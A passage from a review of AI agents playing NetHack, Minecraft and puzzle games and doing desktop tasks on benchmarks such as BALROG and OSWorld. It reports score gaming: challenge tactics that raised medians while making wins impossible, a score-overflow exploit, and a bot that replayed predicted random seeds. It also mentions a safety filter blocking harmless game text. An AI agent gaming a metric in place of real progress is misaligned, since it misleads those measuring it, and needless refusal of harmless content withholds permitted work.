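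Piterbarg and colleagues suggest three reasons why neural agents did worse than the AutoAscend bot: AutoAscend divides the game into strategies, its programmers wrote code to interpret the screen, and it has procedures for correcting errors. To test some of these explanations, they recorded about 110,000 of its games, labelled each action with the strategy behind it, and trained networks to imitate the bot. A network that first predicted the strategy and then the action had a median score 50% higher than one that predicted the action directly. Enlarging the action-choosing part of the direct network did not help, so the improvement came from the division into strategies.

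All the networks performed well below the bot they were imitating, and the trend suggested that more recordings alone would not close the gap. Part of the gap may exist because the recordings included the screen, the actions and the strategies, but not the record of the dungeon that the bot used to make its choices.

### Points without progress

NetHack's score rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon, so a high score usually goes with good play. But an agent can collect points without getting closer to a win. In experiments by Küttler and colleagues, monks trained to raise the score averaged 748 points and reached level 5.4, while those trained to uncover new parts of the dungeon averaged 372 points and reached level 5.3. Some expert human players win while deliberately keeping their score low.

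In the 2021 challenge, too, teams could improve their place with tactics that made a win impossible. Because the median score decided the ranking, they had a strong reason to raise the scores of their weakest characters. Some teams kept these characters on the top level, where the monsters are less dangerous but a character eventually runs out of food. Others ended a game early once it had reached a certain score, to save time for the remaining games.

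NetHack Wiki's *Bot* describes a more extreme case from a 2003 tournament. A player repeatedly pasted the same list of commands into the game until the score exceeded the largest number the program could store, about 2.1 billion.

Hambro and colleagues recommended that future competitions count specific achievements instead of using the score. BALROG, a later benchmark for language models, replaced the score with a measure of progress through the game.

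### Two bots that won

*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that two bots had won NetHack by 2020, both on older versions. Neither showed much general skill at the game.

The first win by a bot, in January 2015, was by one based on BotHack. BotHack, written by krajj7, did not rely on changes that would make the game easier for a bot. But it used a trick that players call pudding farming. It made and killed large numbers of black puddings, a kind of monster, which strengthened the hero and produced useful items. *LuckyMera* (2023) attributes BotHack's success mostly to this exploit, which NetHack's developers later removed.

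The other bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. Computers usually generate these numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, so two games with the same seed and the same key presses unfold identically. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) had already described this.

NetHack had about 4.3 billion possible seeds. pellsson's *SWAGGINZZZ* describes how the bot's creators calculated a tourist's starting belongings for each one and stored them in a table of about 100 GB. The tourist starts with random amounts of gold, darts and food, which are enough to identify the seed. After starting a game on a public server and looking up its seed, the creators could run an exact copy on their own computers.

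The bot then attempted the game in phases on the copy. If an attempt failed, the program went back to the start of the phase and had the hero walk into a wall. This uses up a random number but no game time, so the next attempt would turn out differently. The program saved the successful key presses to replay in the real game. In one late phase, the bot ignored its surroundings and repeated a fixed series of jumps until an attempt happened to end with the Amulet. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds, including six minutes in which a person played the opening.

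This method removed most of what makes NetHack a test. The starting inventory narrowed the possible game states to one, so almost nothing remained hidden. Mistakes also had no lasting consequences, because the hero died only in the copies. NetHack's developers have since blocked this method too.

### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks, and getting a diamond requires making a series of other items first. The player chops logs from a tree, turns them into planks, and uses the planks to make sticks and a crafting table, which are needed for a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace turns into iron for the iron pickaxe needed to mine a diamond.

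The MineRL competition, first held in 2019, gave agents 15 minutes of game time to find a diamond. Agents saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the relevant items they held, and they could craft an item with a single command. In the 2021 version, the first log was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 256 and a diamond 1,024, and the whole chain of items was worth 1,571.

The organisers of the MineRL competition wanted to compare methods of learning, so they prohibited hand-written behaviour. They also reran each finalist's training program from scratch on their own computers, with a limit of 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play. In 2019, they did this in a version of Minecraft with unfamiliar textures and altered controls. Teams could use recordings of human players. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and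 colleagues, 2020) reports that no team found a diamond.

The 2021 competition added an open track that allowed hand-written behaviour and unlimited training. Two teams did well in both tracks, and Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give their average scores:

| Team | Restricted track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 77 | 442 |
| WinOrGoHome | 23 | 646 |

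Agents in the open track found the first diamonds in the competition's history. WinOrGoHome's agent found a diamond in 21 of 100 games. It used reinforcement learning, but the team had designed its set of 20 actions and added rewards for intermediate steps. It also trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted track's limit. X3 wrote rules for everything except chopping trees, which its agent learned, and the agent found a diamond in 10% of games.

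Kanervisto and colleagues explain why it made sense to script some steps and have the agent learn others. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to put down the crafting table, face it and give the right command. This happens once per game, so an agent learning by trial and error has few chances to discover it, but a programmer can write it as a simple rule. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to describe in rules, but an agent gets plenty of practice at it.

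The average score has a weakness here too. An agent that completed the whole chain in 5% of games and scored nothing in the rest would average 79 points, slightly more than the restricted track's winner, which never found a diamond.

### Learning from videos

MineRL's single crafting command makes the game easier than it is for people, who drag items around a menu with the mouse. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to use the mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times per second. At that speed, collecting a log means holding down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. If an agent pressed it at random half of the time, it would succeed with probability

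$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}$$

Such an agent would practically never get its first reward, so it could not learn by trial and error alone. People have uploaded many hours of Minecraft videos, but these don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to predict each action from the frames before and after it. The later frames help because, for example, seeing that a block has just broken makes it easy to infer that the player was hitting it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

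This network then labeled about 70,000 hours of online videos, which became the training data for a second network. The second network had to predict the player's next action from past frames only, as an agent must when it plays.

The agent learned by imitation alone to chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It learned to make stone tools after further training on videos and recordings of the early game. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to make diamond tools, which no computer agent had done before. Trial and error worked on the later steps because imitation had made the early ones likely enough.

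### Learning inside a model of the game

DreamerV3 managed without human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent that learns to predict what its actions will lead to and then practises on its own predictions. Its world model, the network that makes these predictions, keeps a running memory $h_t$ and updates it in three steps:

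$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

DreamerV3 first updates its memory from the previous memory, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and a compressed description $z_{t-1}$ of the last image. From this memory alone, it predicts a description $\hat{z}_t$ of the next image. When the image $x_t$ arrives, it produces a corrected description $z_t$. The belief update for hidden states also predicts and then corrects, but its probabilities come from known rules, whereas DreamerV3 learns everything from experience.

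Training brings the world model's predictions closer to the corrected descriptions, until the model can keep predicting for a while without images. A second network then chooses actions, starting from a remembered moment in a real game, and the world model predicts the results for 16 steps. Finding a diamond takes far more than 16 steps, so a third network estimates the reward still to come after them. The second network learns to choose actions with a higher predicted total reward.

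When it plays, DreamerV3 picks each action directly from its current memory and description, without looking ahead. If its method counts as planning inside a learned model, the planning takes place during training.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. Hafner and colleagues describe the result as reliable, but they report how many of their trained agents ever found a diamond, which can be a high number even if each agent finds diamonds in only a few of its games. This number is therefore not comparable with WinOrGoHome's 21 games out of 100.

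DreamerV3 did not replace Video PreTraining on the harder mouse-and-keyboard controls. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents the later Dreamer 4, still calls a fine-tuned version of the 2022 Video PreTraining agent the strongest earlier Minecraft player with those controls.

### What carries over to another game

AutoAscend beat every learned agent at NetHack, but it can't play anything else, because its rules are for NetHack features such as corpses, altars and fountains. X3 is similarly limited to Minecraft, since its colour rules recognise only that game's blocks. Even a new version of the same game can make a bot's rules obsolete, as happened with BotHack's pudding farming. A scripted bot's score therefore mainly reflects how much its programmers knew about the game.

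A trained network can be just as narrow. Nothing in these results suggests that an agent trained on Minecraft could play NetHack. Baker and colleagues tested their method only on Minecraft, although they expected it to work for other computer tasks. The training method can carry over to other tasks. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and outperformed specialised methods on many of them, but it had to learn each task from its own experience of that task. Language-model agents, which won both NetHack and Minecraft in 2026, start with knowledge of many games.

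## Language models as players: knowing the rules and acting on them, 2022–2026

AutoAscend's programmers took the bot's combat formulas from NetHack's source code and wiki. The same material is often in a language model's training data. From 2022, researchers therefore tested language models as players without further training on the game. The models could often state a rule correctly and still break it while playing.

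### Thinking between actions

The simplest language-model player answers each observation with a command. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model write thoughts as well as commands. If $A$ is the set of game actions and $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent now chooses from

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

A thought changes nothing in the game and brings back no observation. It only becomes part of the model's input, so that after a thought $\hat{a}_t$ the input $c_t$ becomes

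$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Writing out thoughts can help because a model may fail to use a fact that is already in the record of its run. In one ALFWorld run without thoughts, the model did not account for the fact that a sink held no pepper shaker, and it kept producing impossible actions. A note saying that the shaker isn't there and where to look next makes the right action much easier to predict.

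Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld's text-based household tasks. They gave Google's PaLM-540B, with no further training, worked examples that included thoughts written by people. It completed 71% of the tasks in its best trial and 48% in its worst. Without the thoughts, its best trial reached 45%, and an agent trained for ALFWorld by imitation reached 37%. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports that GPT-3 did better than PaLM, with 78.4%, but also mentions difficulty in reproducing the original results.

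Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's performance. They rewrote the worked examples in several ways and tested four newer models on ALFWorld. One version put all the thoughts at the start instead of between the actions, and another replaced them with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task.

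| Model | Original ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% |

Three of the four models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start, so their gains did not come from mixing thought and action. For Claude Opus, though, the placebo cut success almost in half, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for the strongest model. Changing the examples hurt performance most consistently. ReAct's examples always showed the same kind of task the agent had to do. When Verma and colleagues used examples of a different household task, success fell sharply, even though the tasks share most of their steps.

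ReAct's results on ALFWorld still depend heavily on the set-up. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports 80.6% for plain ReAct with one model, while *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports 38.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 20.1% with Gemma 4, a small open model. GPT-5.4-mini completed 95.8% of the tasks that only involve moving an object, but none of those that involve cleaning one first, even with five attempts at each. A model that can find and move a cloth should sometimes manage to rinse it, so a score of exactly zero looks more like the result of missing information, perhaps the wording of a command, than of a general inability to plan. The second paper's own method, which adds a world model, raised Gemma's score on the cleaning tasks from 0% to 74.2%.

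### Voyager

In ReAct, the model has to choose every action separately. *Voyager* (2023) had GPT-4 write whole programs for Minecraft instead, and kept the ones that worked. It goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. One call to the model proposes a task, based on the blocks nearby and the items the agent holds.
2. A second call writes a JavaScript program for the task, using Mineflayer, a set of commands for controlling a Minecraft character.
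3. The harness runs the program and collects any error messages and feedback from the game.
4. A third call checks whether the agent has completed the task. If it has not, the model gets the errors and the criticism and rewrites the program.
5. If the task has succeeded, the program goes into a skill library, where later programs can use it.

*VoyagerVision* (2025) describes two kinds of mistake that the checking step can catch. If an agent fails to make an iron sword because it has too little iron, it should collect more, but if it tries to make a copper sword, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, it should drop the task.

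The skill library shortens the model's planning horizon. Once a program for making a pickaxe works, the model can call it with one decision instead of getting dozens of actions right in a row. Voyager could also use its old library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world. GPT-4 itself did not change, so what Voyager learned was stored in programs that people could read.

Voyager avoided much of what makes Minecraft hard for other agents. It received the nearby blocks as a list, which is privileged information, and Mineflayer turned Voyager's commands into movements. The Video PreTraining agent had to recognise blocks in images and use the mouse and keyboard, so the two agents' results are not comparable.

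### BALROG's six games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with as little help as possible. The model receives the rules, a list of actions and the 16 most recent observations, but no worked examples, and answers with one action. If the action is invalid, the harness reports the error and carries out a default action, such as waiting. Most of the games generate a new layout for each run, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorized solution.

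| Game | What the agent has to do | Turns needed, roughly | Best score with text only, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow an instruction in a small grid world | 10 | 77.6% (GPT-4o) |
| TextWorld | Search rooms, unlock things and cook from a recipe | 100 | 42.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Crafter | Survive and make tools in a flat version of Minecraft | 1,000 | 33.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Baba Is AI | Solve puzzles by changing the rules | 100 | 43.9% (Llama 3.2 90B) |
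| MiniHack | Cross mazes, fight monsters and push boulders in short NetHack levels | 100 | 15.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| NetHack | Play the full game | 10,000–100,000 | 1.6% (o1-preview) |

In Baba Is AI, the rules are words on the board. If the words "wall is stop" form a line, the agent can't walk through walls. It can push one of the words away to cancel the rule, and then build "door is win" to turn a door into the goal. This tests whether an agent can plan when its own moves change the rules.

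BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack give 100 points for a completed task and 0 for anything else. TextWorld counts completed subtasks, and Crafter counts how many of 22 achievements the agent unlocks, from collecting wood to finding a diamond.

For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues measured progress instead of in-game points. Using recorded human games, they estimated how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level $d$, or a given experience level $x$, which measures how much the hero has developed. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates:

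$$\text{progress} = \max\big(\Pr(\text{win} \mid d),\ \Pr(\text{win} \mid x)\big)$$

The score runs from 0% for a hero at the start to 100% for a win. *BALROG*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, lists dungeon levels from 1 to 50 and experience levels from 1 to 30. The score does not measure the fraction of the dungeon explored or the agent's own chance of winning. An agent that runs straight down the stairs gets the same credit as a careful human who reached that depth with a much stronger hero.

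Averaged over all six games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.6% and GPT-4o 32.3%. The best single NetHack run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Gemini scored 0 on TextWorld because Google's software blocked the harmless game text as unsafe.

The agents were bad at searching. In one TextWorld game, a coin lies 20 steps away in a house of 40 rooms. Agents kept going back to rooms they had already seen, and Paglieri and colleagues credit only GPT-4o with finding the coin, in one of 20 attempts. BALROG's harness may have contributed, because a model that receives only the last 16 observations has no record of a room it visited 17 steps ago. Limited memory is less likely to explain why no model solved any of the boulder puzzles, where the difficulty is to avoid pushing a boulder into a corner.

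### Why pictures made some models worse

Paglieri and colleagues also ran five of the games with a picture of the current situation added to the text. TextWorld has no pictures, so their averages cover five games with pictures and six without. The table leaves TextWorld out of both columns.

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
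| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |

The models that did worse still received the full text, so the picture itself must have interfered with their choices.

The games' flat, tiled graphics look unlike the photographs in the models' training data, but this doesn't explain the problem. Paglieri and colleagues redrew Crafter with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which are common online. Scores did not improve, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 37.3% to 25.5%. Claude's gain from pictures in the original games may come from its training in using computers, which requires a model to act on what it sees as well as describe it.

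### The gap between knowing and doing

Paglieri and colleagues noticed that agents in NetHack died from mistakes that the same models could warn against. To check this, they asked seven models five questions about the game, such as whether eating rotten food has consequences, and compared each model's answers with how it played.

The clearest evidence that models can know a rule without acting on it is that all seven concluded a player should avoid rotten food, but five ate it anyway. GPT-4o often died from eating it.

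The evidence about stairs is more mixed. Six of the seven models ended the game by climbing the stairs on the first level, which lead out of the dungeon. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had recognised this as a mistake when asked, but the other four had not, so their failure was at least partly due to ignorance. Similarly, both models that overate had given a wrong answer about overeating, although their instructions during the game warned against it.

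Answering the question is also easier than acting on the answer, because the question already mentions that the food is rotten. In the game, a corpse rots over time, so whether it is safe to eat depends on how long ago the monster died, and BALROG's short history may no longer include the fight. AutoAscend tracked every corpse's age for this reason. A model can therefore state the rule correctly but lack the information it needs to apply it. This explanation doesn't work for the stairs, because NetHack's status line shows the current level.

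The gap has three main explanations: the models misread the situation, they lose track of earlier events, or they were trained on descriptions of acting but not on acting itself. Models play NetHack poorly even when they receive only text, so difficulty with images can't be the whole cause. Researchers have to change one factor at a time to measure how much each contributes.

### Switching the aids on and off

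*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness for six popular games, with separate aids for perception, memory and reasoning. In grid-based games, the perception aid reads the exact position of every object from the game's software and gives it to the model as text. The memory aid supplies recent moves and lessons that another model, OpenAI's o3, has drawn from them. An earlier version, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), gives detailed results for 13 models.

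The table shows average scores over three runs in two of the games: Sokoban, the puzzle that NetHack's boulder levels are based on, and 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together. Random moves score 0 in Sokoban and 100.4 in 2048.

| Game | Model | No aids | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
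| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048 | o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| 2048 | GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, Gemini's and o4-mini's scores rose four- to sixfold when the models were given the positions as text, so their scores from pictures had greatly understated how well they could plan. GPT-4o still solved nothing, so misreading the picture was not its only problem.

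Memory helped the weakest models most in the game 2048, probably only because a record of their moves stopped them from repeating ones that achieved nothing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored between 45 and 70 points without memory, well below random play, and between 98 and 107 with it. o4-mini, which started just below random play, also improved, though its scores without aids varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already beat random play without aids and gained nothing from memory.

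Across all the games, 60% of runs without aids beat random play, compared with 86.7% of runs with them. In Candy Crush, o3 scored 106 points without aids, slightly below random play, and 647 with them, though each score comes from a single run. The perception aid made less difference in Super Mario Bros. and in Ace Attorney, a courtroom mystery, where it used o3's description of the screen instead of the game's own data. Much of the gain in the grid games therefore likely came from access to that data.

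The effect of reasoning is harder to quantify because the two best models, o3 and o1, reason at length before they answer but also differ from the others in many other ways.

### Practice in acting

*lmgame-Bench* also tested the third explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with reinforcement learning on very simple one-box Sokoban puzzles. The model's success rate on such puzzles rose from 11.3% to 24.2%. It also improved on tasks it had not practised, from 9.0% to 29.5% on one version of a block-stacking puzzle and from 7.0% to 19.1% in a simulated online shop. It did not improve at school mathematics, and its success rate at writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

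These tests required the model to write down its thoughts before each answer, and much of the gain must have come from learning to combine thinking and acting in this format, which is simpler than learning to plan. When the researchers dropped the requirement, the untrained model scored 21.1% on Sokoban and 37.9% in the shop, and training raised these scores to at most 24.6% and 43.8%. The benefit of practice was clearer in simplified Tetris, where success without written thoughts rose from 1.6% to more than 30%, although the model had trained only on Sokoban.

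### Memorised scripts and related abilities

*lmgame-Bench* also checked whether models had memorised its games. For Super Mario Bros., the researchers asked six models to put ten shuffled frames of the first level in order. The best model placed about 31% of the frames correctly, and the models' accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with how well they played. With only six models, however, even a fairly strong correlation could go undetected.

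For Ace Attorney, the researchers asked models to write out parts of the script and measured how closely the results matched fan transcripts. Models that came closer to the script also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77 across 11 models. The researchers then changed the names, reworded the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. Across six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The researchers report that it disappeared, but 0.62 is still high, and it lost statistical significance partly because there were only six models. The original correlation also does not prove that models scored higher because they remembered the script, since a better model may be better both at remembering text and at solving mysteries.

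The same work compared game scores with 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores, and Ace Attorney scores with language scores. A formula combining five abilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the models' Sokoban results, but only 0.25 with their results in the game 2048. Since the comparison used eight models and the formula had six adjustable numbers, a close match is weak evidence that a game measures those abilities.

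### What had changed by 2026

The improvement is easiest to see in puzzles. In August 2026, Migdał reported results on levels from *Baba Is You*, the commercial game behind Baba Is AI, in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved all eight introductory levels in each of three attempts. All of these except GPT-5.5 solved 14 of the 15 levels in the next stage, with one attempt per level. No model solved the remaining level, Sunken Temple, although Gemini 3.7 Flash spent four hours and 536 million tokens on it.

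These results are not directly comparable with the 43.9% from 2024, because the levels differ and Migdał used harnesses designed for coding agents. But better harnesses can't explain all of the progress, since Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 6 of the 15 levels and its successor solved 14 in the same harness. Migdał also checked whether the models already knew the solutions and found no sign that they did.

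*Baba is Agent*, a smaller test from earlier in the year, ran each model once on each of eight introductory levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. In Migdał's repeated attempts, GPT-5.5 came out ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100% to 92%, so a one-level difference in a single run is weak evidence that one model is better.

Some models still struggle to balance thinking with trying things out. Migdał describes earlier versions of Grok and Gemini Flash as acting a lot and thinking too little. The small Qwen3.8 27B instead tried to work out the whole solution in advance without exploring the board, and succeeded in only 21% of its attempts at the introductory levels.

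Other weaknesses from 2024 have also become much smaller. BALROG's agents had trouble placing one object next to another in BabyAI, but in 2026 Fernandes and colleagues' small model did so in most runs with a better harness. A language-model agent won NetHack in September 2026, where no model had previously scored above 1.6%. In the May 2026 NYU Tandon interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Julian Togelius, a professor who studies AI in games, concluded from an updated game benchmark that all language models fail at video games. The interview came before both the NetHack win and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

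Systematic exploration has improved too, but sometimes with a lot of help. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a custom game of ten rooms, where the player must find three keys and work out how a crank turns one of the rooms. No agent had finished it between April and August 2026. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* explains that the harness makes the model update its hypotheses at every step, and keeps a map of causes and effects and a log of past actions. These aids handle the record-keeping that BALROG's agents did so poorly. The developer had also adjusted the harness the night before, so the success can't be credited to the new model alone.

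In some games, agents still fail to act on what they know. In 2026, Epoch AI had agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game with 21 objectives. In the basic version, agents played ten times and took their own notes, but they struggled to learn from them. When the researchers then gave them all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of, the agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model.

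## Desktop tasks: from finding the button to tracking hidden state, 2024–2026

Office work on a computer poses many of the same problems as a game, but the agent usually gets no list of legal moves or text description of the situation and has to work mainly from a picture of the screen. In 2024, desktop agents often failed because they clicked in the wrong place. By 2026, they could usually find the button, and more of their failures came from losing track of facts that were not on the screen.

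### OSWorld and the problem of clicking

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, released in April 2024, runs a real operating system with real applications inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that testers can reset after every run. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, for example with certain files already in place. The agent receives a screenshot and responds with a mouse or keyboard action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or dragging. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, agents can also receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the files and settings are correct.

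The best model in 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. XLANG Lab found that the models' main weaknesses were grounding and knowledge of how the software works. To press a button, a model that works from screenshots has to give the button's coordinates. On a 1280-by-720-pixel screen, a 20-by-20-pixel icon covers 0.04% of the image. Even a model that correctly identifies the icon and its function will miss it by clicking 15 pixels to the left of its centre. ALFRED's agents had similar difficulty marking objects in 2019.

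In July 2025, XLANG Lab repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Scores from before and after the repair are therefore not strictly comparable, but the rise since 2024 is far too large for the repair to explain. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August, from a single run with at most 100 steps per task, and an agent system called Intelligence-Indeed at 90.2%. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev.

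Grounding has also improved when tested separately. In ScreenSpot-Pro, models must locate elements on the high-resolution screens of professional software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scores 92.7% on this test without extra tools, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OSWorld's tasks are short, however. They take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and most involve only one application.

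### When users choose the tasks

An agent that scores well on prepared tasks may not be good at what people ask for. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that users made up. A user sets up a computer in the cloud, types a task and watches two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user then picks the better agent and marks each attempt as correct or incorrect. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes. Most of its 1,058 participants were paid.

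To turn the votes into a ranking, Wang and colleagues gave each agent $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and chose the strengths that best fit the votes, assuming that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

They converted each strength to a score of $1000 + 400\log_{10}(e^{\beta_m})$, which is the Elo scale used in chess. First place leads fifth by 124 points on this scale, which means it would win about 67% of comparisons between the two.

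| Agent | Elo score | Marked correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |

Several rankings from scripted tests reversed on users' tasks. UI-TARS-1.5 had beaten Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but did worse than it on these tasks. OpenAI's Operator had beaten Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two web-browsing tests but also fell behind it on users' tasks. The largest change was for CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. Its developers had reported 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a record at the time, but it came fifth among users.

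The paper calls these reversals "striking", which is a little strong. Claude Sonnet 4 came first both on users' tasks and among the five agents that the paper compares on OSWorld. CoAct-1's rank is uncertain, because its 41.8% is based on 110 votes and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

One likely cause is that users write differently from benchmark designers. The users' instructions averaged 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. CoAct-1 did well on technical tasks, but on everyday ones it often used code where a few clicks would have been better, and users watching the screen couldn't see the resulting errors. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's and recalculated the scores for each group. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's, which suggests that part of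 its OSWorld score reflected familiarity with that kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups.

The best predictor of users' votes was whether the agent had done the task correctly. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the faster one. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, though this is only a correlation.

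Many of the agents' errors involved memory. When converting a series of files, for example, even Claude Sonnet 4 often lost track of what it still had to do. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Barretto and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark for this kind of long, repetitive work. For the successor to OSWorld, XLANG Lab instead chose tasks that are long because their steps depend on one another.

### OSWorld 2.0

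*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They range from filing a visa application to reconstructing a machine part from a drawing. Two people completed each task before its release to make sure it was possible.

Each task comes with a prepared user history, in which names, dates and amounts agree across emails, bank records and old forms. Only the final state is scored, so the agent can take any route. Ordinary programs check most of the 27 or so checkpoints per task. A language model with a yes-or-no checklist judges the rest, such as whether an edited image looks right, and its judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

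In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. In one, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. Partway through, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from \$1,000 to \$2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only once will apply rules that were correct when it read them but that the manager has since changed.

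In six tasks, the agent needs to ask the user about missing or contradictory information. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. One of these tasks is an application to study in the United States that requires proof of \$18,000, but the bank certificate in the folder shows only \$12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

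Other forms of hidden state are much more common. There are 43 tasks that require the agent to infer something the instruction doesn't state, 43 that require it to keep track of many items, and 39 that contain outdated or conflicting information. Some tasks belong to more than one group.

### An expense claim, step by step

In one task, a user has attended a conference and given a talk, and wants the agent to claim the costs. The agent starts with the expense guidelines open, along with tabs for email, a bank account and the expense system. A recorded run took 493 steps:

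1. At step 9, the agent reads the account codes in the guidelines, such as 10120 for conference flights. It will need them when it fills in the form, almost 300 steps later.
2. It searches the inbox for receipts. One receipt, for four nights' accommodation, lists \$1,846.00 for the nights, \$260.61 for service and \$247.38 for taxes. The agent has to use the total, \$2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which are in neither the instruction nor the emails.
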